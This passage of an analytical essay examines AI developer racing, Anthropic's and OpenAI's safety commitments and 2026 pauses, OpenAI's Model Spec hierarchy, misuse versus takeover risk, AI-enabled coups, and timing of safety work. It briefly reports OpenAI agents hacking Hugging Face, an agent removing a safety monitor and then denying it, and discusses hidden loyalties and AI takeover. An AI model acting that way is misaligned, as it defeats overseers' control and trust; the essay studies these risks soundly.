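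Baum thought outside measures alone were not enough because people's reactions to them can determine whether they work. Laws that make dog owners clean up after their dogs succeed with hardly any enforcement. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more burning, because some people believe it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. A safety rule that AI researchers regarded as an insult or a formality could similarly fail, or make them less careful.

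He listed several ways to work on motives directly, including encouraging social norms among researchers, sending messages through people they respect, and stigmatising AI that isn't beneficial. There had been little research on promoting beneficial AI, so he borrowed examples from other subjects such as environmental protection. His framework is therefore useful for deciding what to look at, but not for predicting how much a norm will improve safety when a rival is three months behind.

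### When safety pays

Some people who want to win the race to AGI argue that wanting to win gives them a reason to spend more on safety. As AI becomes more powerful, they expect the public, the press, governments and company boards to demand evidence that it is safe. A developer whose system had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not get permission to use it, any more than a drug company could sell a medicine with that risk. The developer's ability to show that its system is safe would then determine how soon it could deploy the system.

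They compare this with covid. In February 2020 most people were ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later the United States was in lockdown. They concede that the response was clumsy and expect the same of the response to AGI. But an overcautious public would make a convincing safety case even more valuable. The argument also doesn't require anyone to believe in human extinction, since businesses won't rely on a system that might break the law.

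An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose an AGI is worth 100 to the developer that finishes first and 40 to the one that finishes second. A developer that skipped the safety work would finish first, with only a 30% chance that outsiders would accept its system. If it did the work, it would finish second, with a 90% chance of acceptance.

Skip the safety work: 0.30 × 100 = 30

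Do the safety work: 0.90 × 40 = 36

Safety is profitable here, but it would stop being so if the chance of an unsafe system being accepted rose above 36%. The argument therefore depends on outsiders who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one and are able to refuse the unsafe one. It is weaker for systems that a developer uses only internally, since these need no customer's approval. Developers also benefit from convincing people that a system is safe, which is easier than making it safe if those people can't check.

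Governments have given developers mixed signals about safety. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A developer with better evidence of safety might have avoided that delay. But according to The Next Web, the Pentagon signed deals with Anthropic's competitors that were willing to accept fewer restrictions, so an important customer was rewarding companies for asking less of it.

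### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it published in September 2023, provides a test of the theories. The original version set stricter levels of safeguards for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

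It lasted about 29 months. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a third version, and Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement some of the later safeguards alone. RAND, a research organisation, had found that the highest standard of security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

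Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a "collective action problem" as the central reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told Time more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

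The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix makes some of Anthropic's conduct depend on what its rivals do. The commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one year, measured at the 2018–2024 rate.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
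| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
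| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case of concern in the race model. Anthropic may then argue that its own models add little to the risk others already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company.

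Other developers had written similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

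The race model predicted the direction of this change well. In the model, the leading developer sets its level of safety according to the size of its lead, and Anthropic's first conditional promise expires when Anthropic loses its lead. But the prediction and the policy are not fully independent, because a company that describes its position as a collective action problem is already using the model's logic. The model also doesn't explain why Anthropic made an unconditional promise in 2023.

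Baum's inside measures explain that earlier period better. Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. From May 2025, Anthropic also met its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it described the cost as reasonable. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks, which turned a voluntary norm into an outside measure. The norms held while they were easy to follow, but Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause before keeping it became difficult.

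The argument that safety is in developers' interest led to the least accurate prediction here. Its supporters expected political pressure to grow as AI became more capable, but Anthropic gave the lack of such pressure as one of its reasons for the change.

### The critics' reply

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories. They include Nate Soares of MIRI and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting faster AI development.

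Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, as it has been accused of doing. The charge that it did so quietly is harder to defend, because the company announced the change and published its reasons on the same day. The new version of its pledges also added regular public reports on risk, with outside review for some of them. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it chose, but rivals and investors can't rely on that as they could on a promise to pause.

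The Center had made a more theoretical objection in its newsletter earlier in the year. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* argues that looser commitments speed up AI development, which then encourages developers to loosen them further. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same process, in which each team lowers its precautions slightly in response to the others. If the critics are right, Anthropic helped to create the situation it said it was preparing for.

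The statement is one of Baum's inside measures, an attempt to stigmatize Anthropic, a company whose staff care about safety. It did not stop the sale of shares. Its effect on the company's researchers may take longer to appear and will be harder to measure.

### OpenAI stops and starts

OpenAI's conduct fits the race model less well. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks, and slowed its release.

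Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it intended to release next. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run remained on hold and that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

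Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they made opposite decisions under the same financial pressure.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that month that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet.

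During that pause OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, along with a statement by OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead and ranked behind Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

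Anyone forecasting from the two-team example with e = 1 would have expected OpenAI to press on. But with e = 0.5 and no information, both teams in the same model choose total safety. Nobody had measured these inputs for OpenAI, so the model was compatible with either a pause or a refusal to pause. The version in which teams misjudge the risk fits the events better, because the hacking gave OpenAI evidence that its shortcuts were more dangerous than it had assumed. Axios notes that most of the company's safety framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

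The argument that safety is in developers' interest was partly right. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached customers because OpenAI could not satisfy itself that the model was good enough, which is close to what the argument predicts. But OpenAI itself refused to release the model, whereas the argument was that refusal would come mainly from outsiders. The two pauses also affected training, which the public doesn't see.

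Baum's emphasis on motives looks stronger. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Several senior people had already left, including the head of safety systems. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce experts has a commercial reason to take their ethical concerns seriously, and the race model leaves this out.

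OpenAI may also have had less noble reasons to pause. It was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so a pause in training may have been less of a sacrifice than usual. The pauses also came to less than a month in total, and OpenAI stayed among the leaders. They show that a developer will give up some weeks for safety, but not what it would do if safety required a year.

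At the end of November OpenAI proposed that developers be required to show that their safeguards work before taking AI past agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground, and that OpenAI's own pause had set it back competitively. Anthropic made the same argument in February, but OpenAI made it after pausing. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest shared rules as one remedy.

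To help establish a common measure of progress, OpenAI published its record of how well its models predict text. The race model gives a reason to be careful about publishing such figures. In its two-team table, letting every team know every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42% when e = 0.5 and μ = 1, but raises it from 8% to 23% when e = 1 and μ = 4. Publishing is therefore safer after rivals have agreed to limits than before.

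### A record of promises and outcomes

These cases are too few to estimate how often developers decide in favour of safety. Suppose an analyst counts Anthropic's change of policy as a decision against safety, and OpenAI's two pauses and its shelved model as three decisions for it. Three out of four is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Thirty out of forty would narrow the interval to between 59% and 87% if the decisions were independent, but they wouldn't be entirely independent, because a few companies make them while watching one another.

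The cases are also a biased sample. A company that pauses has reason to announce it, whereas one that considers a pause and decides against it usually says nothing. A useful record would therefore start with promises to pause rather than pauses. For each promise, researchers would record the date, the condition that should trigger the pause, the expected delay in weeks, whether the condition was met and what the developer did. They would need a separate entry for promises that a developer withdraws before they are due. Otherwise, the statistics would omit Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company replaced before it had to keep it.

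Two more facts would help to separate the theories. One is how far ahead the developer was when it made the decision, because under the race model developers keep fewer promises when rivals are close. The other is who could see the decision and punish it. If developers keep promises mainly when a customer or regulator can refuse the product, that supports the argument that safety pays. If they keep promises about hidden training runs just as often when many of their staff object to breaking them, Baum's inside measures explain more of why they keep them.

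Companies would have to disclose decisions that they now keep private, perhaps to an auditor who published only the totals. Researchers could start recording these decisions now, without a safe design. By the time a design arrived, they could then see how many weeks of delay developers had accepted and how close their rivals had been at the time.

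## Who controls the system, and does that depend on the design?

A developer could keep all its promises about safety and the outcome could still be terrible. Suppose a company finishes a safe AGI on time and the system does whatever its operators ask. It plans a country's flood defences very well, but if a general then seizes the data centre and asks for a list of everyone likely to join a protest, it compiles the list just as well. Of the four steps to a good outcome, only C, good use by the people in control, has failed.

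The less a design determines who controls an AGI, the more we can learn about control before the design exists. Bill Hibbard forecast in 2003, without relying on a design, that rich organisations would own the largest AIs. But control also includes who can give the system orders and who can retrain it, and these depend partly on how engineers build it.

### Alignment can also help the wrong people

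Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that work to stop an AGI from turning on people can make it easier for some people to use it against others. They use "AGI" for systems that do every kind of intellectual work much better than people, and they assume that such a system could overpower humanity. An AGI whose goals differ from those its designers intended has a reason to gather power, because power helps with almost any goal. But aligning its goals with theirs gives the designers command of a system that could overpower everyone else. Successful alignment also removes an obstacle for a would-be dictator, who can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions.

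Both halves of the argument have critics. Some doubt that a misaligned AGI would seek extreme power, since a moderate amount might serve its goals nearly as well, or the system might act on learned habits and have no overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system could take power with very little effort, and that training could also produce habits of seeking power. They accept that an AI with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, might be less dangerous than one that wants to maximise pleasure for ever.

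The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the risk of misuse follows from the definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. If an AGI serves a group's goals, members can use it against outsiders, but a group that includes everyone whose interests matter morally has no outsiders. They conclude that the risk doesn't follow from the definition, and look for its source in the techniques developers use.

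Companies use ratings of a model's answers to train it to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. A small amount of further training can remove the refusals while leaving the model helpful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they examine only a few and call the matter speculative.

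Such techniques may still be worth using. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of them cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 5% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 10%. If the two can't both happen, the total risk falls from 22% to 15%. Control arrangements that then reduced the chance of misuse to 3% would bring the total down to 8%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour three approaches that might reduce one risk without adding to the other:

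- Research on robustness tries to keep a system's behaviour stable in strange or hostile conditions, so that users can't talk it out of its limits.
- AI control methods are safeguards meant to work even if the AI is trying to defeat them.
- Governance includes outside risk assessments, legal liability and measures to slow the race between developers. They think it the most promising, because such measures rarely reduce one danger by increasing the other.

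The case for AI control methods is weaker than it looks because an owner who can safely get useful work out of an untrustworthy AGI also gains power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that robustness has a drawback too, since nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose designers had chosen its goals badly.

### Obedience and fixed values

The design affects control most by determining whether a system follows its operators as their wishes change or keeps the values it started with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these dynamic and static alignment. They expect dynamic alignment to allow more misuse, because an operator can adjust a plan along the way and the AI will follow the changes. Static alignment carries more risk of takeover, because an AI that once agreed with its operators may disagree after they change their minds.

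The two designs also give power to different people. An obedient system serves whoever holds the controls today, so the general in the opening example gains control of it by taking the building. A system with fixed values gives most of the power to the people who chose those values. It might refuse the general's order, but it might also refuse a legitimate government trying to correct a mistake in the system's values. Many safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it or shut it down, but a system that accepts correction from anyone in charge will also accept it from a usurper.

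A designer could try to combine the two by making the system obey within a few fixed limits. Someone must then decide what the limits are and who may change them. Researchers can study that decision without knowing how a future AGI will work, because companies already make it for their current models.

### Weights and computing power

Even if a system's values are meant to be fixed, anyone who can retrain it can change them. Anyone who can type to a model can try to trick it. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, they can change its habits. Editing the model's internal representations requires access to its inner workings, which normally only the developer has. Anyone who steals the weights gains all of these powers, and publishing the weights gives them to everyone. But publication also lets independent researchers study safety and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise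 AI.

The cost of computing limits how many copies each person can run. Suppose one copy of an AGI costs $10 an hour. If its weights were public, many people could afford a single copy, but a million copies would cost $240 million a day. If one copy is enough to cause a disaster, such as by helping someone design a virus, whether the weights are public matters most. If the danger requires a million copies, as running a police state might, control stays with the few organisations that own enough chips, at least until the price falls.

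The design affects how much computing each copy needs and how easily a little retraining removes its limits. It doesn't determine who owns the chips, whether a company publishes the weights, how well it guards them or what a government may order it to do. Analysts can study those facts now, and some change quickly. In December 2026 the best model with published weights was about three months behind the best closed ones, so a plan that relies on keeping weights secret may gain only a few months.

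### Who may instruct OpenAI's models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows how one developer divides authority today. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

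The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out five levels of authority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the October 2026 changes and found that they left this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only the Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies under it | Nothing in a conversation, including OpenAI's own messages |
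| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages that users often can't see | Root rules and OpenAI's later system messages |
| Developer | Businesses that build products with the model | Root and system rules |
| User | People who use those products | All the levels above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, such as not swearing | Any developer or user, even by implication |

A user can override some of the model's guidelines implicitly. For example, asking it to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A user can also get a one-sided argument, but only by asking for it explicitly. No user can get help building a bomb, which a root rule forbids, or discuss a subject that the product's developer has ruled out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain changeable defaults, with firm limits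 only where people need protection.

The design therefore makes the models mostly obedient, with some fixed limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends this as a way of limiting the company's own power. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to obey only instructions it considered good for society, OpenAI would be deciding what is moral for everyone. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue, and thinks the gap between the two approaches has widened.

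OpenAI still decides where the limits are. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Outsiders can comment but have no vote. The rule that even OpenAI's messages can't override the root level offers some protection against an executive who wants to slip in an order during a conversation, but not against people with the authority to rewrite the Spec or train a model on a different one.

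The October revision shows on a small scale how the limits can change. It moved a rule that models should control the side effects of their actions from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though the answer he got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference. The same revision added a section telling models to support oversight, correction and shutdown.

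The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they don't yet fully comply. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The Spec also has little influence on models that other people run. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had already asked whether capable open models make it irrelevant. That depends on how dangerous those models are, because rules for the most capable system still matter if the others are much weaker.

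### Plans for a system nobody has built

Several writers have proposed control arrangements for AGI itself. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a government-led project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the US government should take over AGI development. The government might not need to nationalise the companies, because the Defense Production Act lets it direct scarce supplies and compel firms to accept contracts. It could perhaps use these powers to claim the computing power that rivals need, although experts dispute whether this would work.

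Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with binding power over training new models and expanding their permissions. Either senior leaders or technical staff could call an emergency pause. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power. Engineers would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed ability, and each time "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. Over a hundredfold increase, reporting at every doubling would produce six reports, while reporting at every sixfold increase, the interval Google DeepMind used for running tests, would produce two.

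During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt died. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) cites this secrecy as a reason to doubt that a national AGI project would remain under democratic control.

Bostrom's alternative is for one or more corporations to build AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government would set safety rules and could halt development, but would promise not to seize the companies. He relies on property law because it is old and well tested, and because powerful shareholders would have a personal interest in defending it. Companies could also spread their data centres across several countries, and use hardware that a set number of key-holders, perhaps five out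 of nine, could jointly disable remotely. Bostrom regards the present industry as a partial version of this model and offers it mainly for comparison with other models.

He also argues that it would be fairer, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, shared a national project equally and nobody else had a stake, the coefficient would be

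1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that ownership of the world's shares is slightly more equal, at 0.90 to 0.92. But those figures measure wealth, and votes can be distributed very differently. He allows for several classes of share, some with one vote and others with as many as 1,000. If founders owned 1% of the shares and each of those carried 1,000 votes, while every other share carried one, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer votes to be widely spread too, but his model doesn't guarantee it.

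In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for changes in priorities that people with different politics could all accept, rather than recommending a particular institution. Suppose one person rates the importance of international coordination at 3 out of 10 and another rates it at 6. If superintelligence makes failures of coordination more dangerous, perhaps both should add 2, even though they would still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues argue for similar shifts towards reducing AI risk, avoiding turbulence and making sure that the enormous benefits of superintelligence aren't wasted.

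They suggest that preventing a global disaster could involve favouring paths that give some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world. Neutrality about who controls the system has limits here, because whether anyone should accept such a path depends heavily on who the actor is.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on coups, which have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials who can refuse. This could happen in three ways. A head of state could replace human staff with AIs loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that pass security tests and are later used by an army. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power. Davidson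 and colleagues want developers to forbid such uses, audit models for hidden loyalties and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

The four analyses make different assumptions about the technology. The developments in the last column would undermine them.

| Analysis | What it assumes about the technology | What would make it obsolete |
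|---|---|---|
| Centralised US project | AGI requires large training runs that one government can monopolise, and tests during development can reveal danger | Cheap training that many groups can afford, or systems that become dangerous by learning after they leave the project |
| Open global investment | AGI requires a lot of capital, and companies can keep control of what they build | An AGI powerful enough for its operators to ignore courts and shareholders, or equally good models with published weights |
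| Policy aims for superintelligence | Machines could replace almost all human labour and greatly speed up invention | Progress slow enough for ordinary politics to keep up |
| AI-enabled coups | AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists, and a few people control the best systems | Equally capable AI in many independent hands, with reliable ways to detect hidden loyalties |

None of the four needs a particular safe design. They depend much more on what AGI costs, how many organisations can run it and how suddenly it becomes powerful. A government can track the cost and the number of organisations, and revise its plans as they change. A sudden rise in power is harder to prepare for, because it might leave no time to revise them.

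### Deciding early or leaving it to the leader

Some people object to settling control arrangements early because doing so may entrench the wrong people. A board appointed today would reflect today's governments and companies, and a rule that gave founders 91% of the votes would be hard to undo once the founders controlled an AGI. Others expect early arrangements to be too weak, because the people they restrain may rewrite them as soon as they become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Bostrom shares this second worry. He thinks any structure will come under great strain as AGI approaches, so it must give powerful people reasons to keep supporting it.

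The reply to those who would wait is that if nobody else has decided who may direct an AGI, the organisation that builds it first will decide, and it may then be strong enough to reject any later arrangement. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that rules can come too early as well as too late, which is Collingridge's dilemma again. The reply is most convincing if one developer could gain a lasting advantage. If several developers remain about equally advanced for years, there will be more time to see how the systems work before deciding who may direct them.

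The two objections also call for opposite remedies. Making an arrangement harder to change protects it from pressure but makes a bad one last longer. Planners can partly avoid this conflict by making it easy to restrict an AGI and hard to give it or its operators more power. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly lets staff or leaders stop the project but requires evidence of safety before it moves to the next stage.

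Suppose a board, a court and a regulator must all approve any expansion of a system's powers, and a would-be dictator has an independent 10% chance of controlling each. The chance of controlling all three is 0.1%. If approval from any one were enough, the chance would be 27%. In reality the risks would be linked, because one president might appoint the members of all three. Requiring all three approvals would also make it harder to approve a useful change, such as letting the system repair a dangerous flaw.

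### Measuring how easily people can redirect a system

Researchers could test how far control depends on the design by training two copies of a current model, one to obey its operator within a few limits and the other to follow fixed values. Separate teams would then try to make each copy do a harmless task it was trained to refuse. Some teams could only prompt the model, others could fine-tune it, and others would have the weights. If $1,000 of retraining redirected both copies, control would depend mainly on who held the weights. If redirecting the obedient copy cost $1,000 and redirecting the other cost $10 million, control would depend heavily on the design.

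A similar experiment could test the defence against secret loyalties. Researchers would hide a loyalty in some models, leave others unchanged and ask independent auditors to tell them apart. If the auditors caught all 20 disloyal models with few false alarms, researchers could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of models like those. The result might not apply to an AGI that tried to deceive the auditors, but failure on today's models would be a clear warning.

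Testing the arrangements themselves requires evidence of what happens when following them becomes a disadvantage. Researchers could record every change to a developer's firm limits, who asked for it and what the developer would have lost by keeping the old rule. Governments could run exercises in which a president orders an AGI board to approve a forbidden use, and see whether the board refuses. If rules that need outside consent survive this pressure more often than rules a company can rewrite alone, that is a good reason to establish outside consent before anyone has an AGI. If both kinds of rules are broken or dropped equally often, it would be better to work on preventing any one group from controlling the weights and chips.

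## Can the implementation work be left until the end?

Researchers who could study the cost, adoption and control of a safe AGI today might still do it better later. They would know what the design was, they could run the system and measure it, and AIs might do much of the work. Someone with a limited budget might therefore do more good by saving it for the last few years. This argument is harder to answer than the claim that nobody can know anything yet, because it can be true even if early work has some value.

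Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect late work to be worth more if takeoff is slow, meaning that years or decades pass between AI that roughly matches people and AI that far exceeds them. Researchers would then know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match that about climate change, and people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Starting early has some advantages, but that much later work would probably outweigh them.

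They conclude that safety researchers today should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, which would leave little time for anyone else to contribute. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance and would leave 1,000 person-years of safety work in total, while a slow one has an 80% chance and would allow 100,000. If every doubling of the total helps equally, the value of one extra year is proportional to

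0.20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0002 for the fast takeoff

0.80 ÷ 100,000 = 0.000008 for the slow one

The extra year is worth 25 times as much if it is spent preparing for the fast takeoff, although that takeoff is only a quarter as likely. The same reasoning applies to implementation, where an early plan for who is allowed to stop an AGI is most valuable if nobody will have time to write one later.

### Byrnes on late-stage safety work

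Steven Byrnes agrees that some late-stage safety work is unavoidable. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023), he gives the example that until an AGI's code exists, nobody can ask what a bug in a particular line would do, or what would happen if a cosmic ray flipped a bit. He also expects people to discover larger problems only when they are well into building the system. He has said elsewhere that he wouldn't be too surprised if late-stage work made up 90% of the useful hours.

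But Byrnes rejects two conclusions that people draw from this. One is that developers should hurry towards AGI so that the important work can begin. He compares this to putting every safety researcher into hibernation and waking them years later. The late-stage work will happen whenever AGI arrives, so an earlier arrival only shortens the time before it. He therefore sometimes refuses to tell other safety researchers how he thinks AGI will work, because a correct idea might bring it closer. He would rather they planned for each possible answer, or worked on something else until somebody published the idea.

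The other conclusion is that funders should move money from today's researchers to late-stage ones. Byrnes agrees that late-stage researchers will know more, but expects them to be short of time, because somebody less careful will probably deploy an AGI if they take too long. More staff can't always make up for this. If a problem has six steps that take four months each, and each step needs the result of the one before, six teams will take two years, the same as one team. He thinks research into basic concepts is especially likely to have steps that must be done in order. Complex tools also take time to build and debug, and a laboratory that hires very quickly has to train its new staff.

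Persuading people is slow too. Evolution and plate tectonics won acceptance gradually, partly as stubborn opponents died and a new generation replaced them. Byrnes also expects that arranging a delay will be harder near the end, when many powerful groups can see that a sprint to AGI is feasible.

Having a faulty system to examine might help less than people hope. Researchers could watch an early AGI deceive them and still not know how to stop it. They could apply a patch that only made the system better at avoiding detection. Or they could discover that their whole approach was wrong, with no time to start again.

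Enrico Fermi's 1942 nuclear reactor is an example of both early and late work. Fermi thought of control rods before anyone built the reactor, and they worked. One critic of Byrnes pointed out that nearly all the labour must have gone into turning the idea into real rods. Byrnes replied by imagining that Fermi knew of no material that absorbs neutrons and had to test one after another. A rival who purified uranium faster and built larger reactors would not be helping Fermi, because Fermi would already have what he needed except time.

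### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's safety plan, complained in the comments that Byrnes had misdescribed his opponents. Kaj Sotala, whom Byrnes had cited, was not proposing anything like hibernation. Shah didn't know of anyone who seriously held the crude view, and predicted that refuting it would mainly persuade people already on Byrnes's side that their opponents were stupid.

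Byrnes then edited his post to cover the better argument in more detail. It holds that late-stage work will go better if it comes sooner, because computers keep improving while researchers lack the right algorithm. Whoever finds the algorithm later will have more spare hardware to run it on, so takeoff may be more sudden. Byrnes still disagreed, because the argument requires guessing which obstacle to AGI will be overcome last. He thinks today's computers are already more than powerful enough, in which case hurrying gains nothing. He also maintained that some people do hold the crude view, and pointed to another comment on the post.

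A commenter who strongly agreed with Byrnes added that safety research does need some capable systems. If machine learning had stopped improving for 50 years after 2007, safety researchers would eventually have run out of useful work, because they need hints about what AGI will look like and something to test their techniques on. The commenter thought researchers were very far from running out. They are even further from it now, since the 2026 experiments on cheating agents used models that can write programs and copy one another. Safety research's need for capable systems is therefore a good reason to study existing ones, but only weakly supports hurrying to build more capable ones.

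### Designs that nobody can fix

In the worst case, developers who leave the implementation work until the end find out too late that their design can't be fixed. Byrnes's *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020) considers designs that developers could make safe only by going back and taking a different route to AGI, and designs that have no safe version. One example is an AGI that tries to do what its supervisor wants. As it learns and reflects, its idea of what the supervisor wants keeps changing, until it no longer matches what the supervisor actually wants. Developers might learn how to build this system without learning how to prevent that change. People's goals aren't stable either, so copying the brain would not by itself make an AGI's goals stable.

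He thinks the danger is greatest under four conditions:

- Almost anyone can run the AGI, for example with free code on ordinary computers.
- The argument that it is unsafe is complicated, or nobody has found one.
- Nobody has an easy, low-risk way to test a proposed fix.
- A safer kind of AGI would take many more years, or is impossible.

If all four held, Byrnes would expect attempts at a ban to fail. Some people would take the risk because they thought AGI was the only way to stop climate change. Others would believe they had a fix, and no critic could prove them wrong. They might continue through a series of worsening accidents, each time hoping the next AGI would repair the damage done by the last one.

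One commenter hoped the accidents would frighten governments into banning AGI, as they have banned human cloning and biological weapons. Byrnes replied that as many as eight countries may have secret biological weapons programmes, and far more people might be able to experiment with AGI in secret. In 2026 the first condition holds only for models with published weights.

Researchers should compare kinds of AGI early, because switching later loses more time. Suppose two kinds each need ten years of work and have nothing in common. If researchers find a fatal flaw in one after two years and switch, they will finish two years behind anyone who carries on with it. Switching after nine years would put them nine years behind. Leads in the AI industry are a few months, so even the two-year gap would be too long without an agreement among developers. Byrnes therefore called safety work urgent even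 if AGI were centuries away.

### Ord on early and late work

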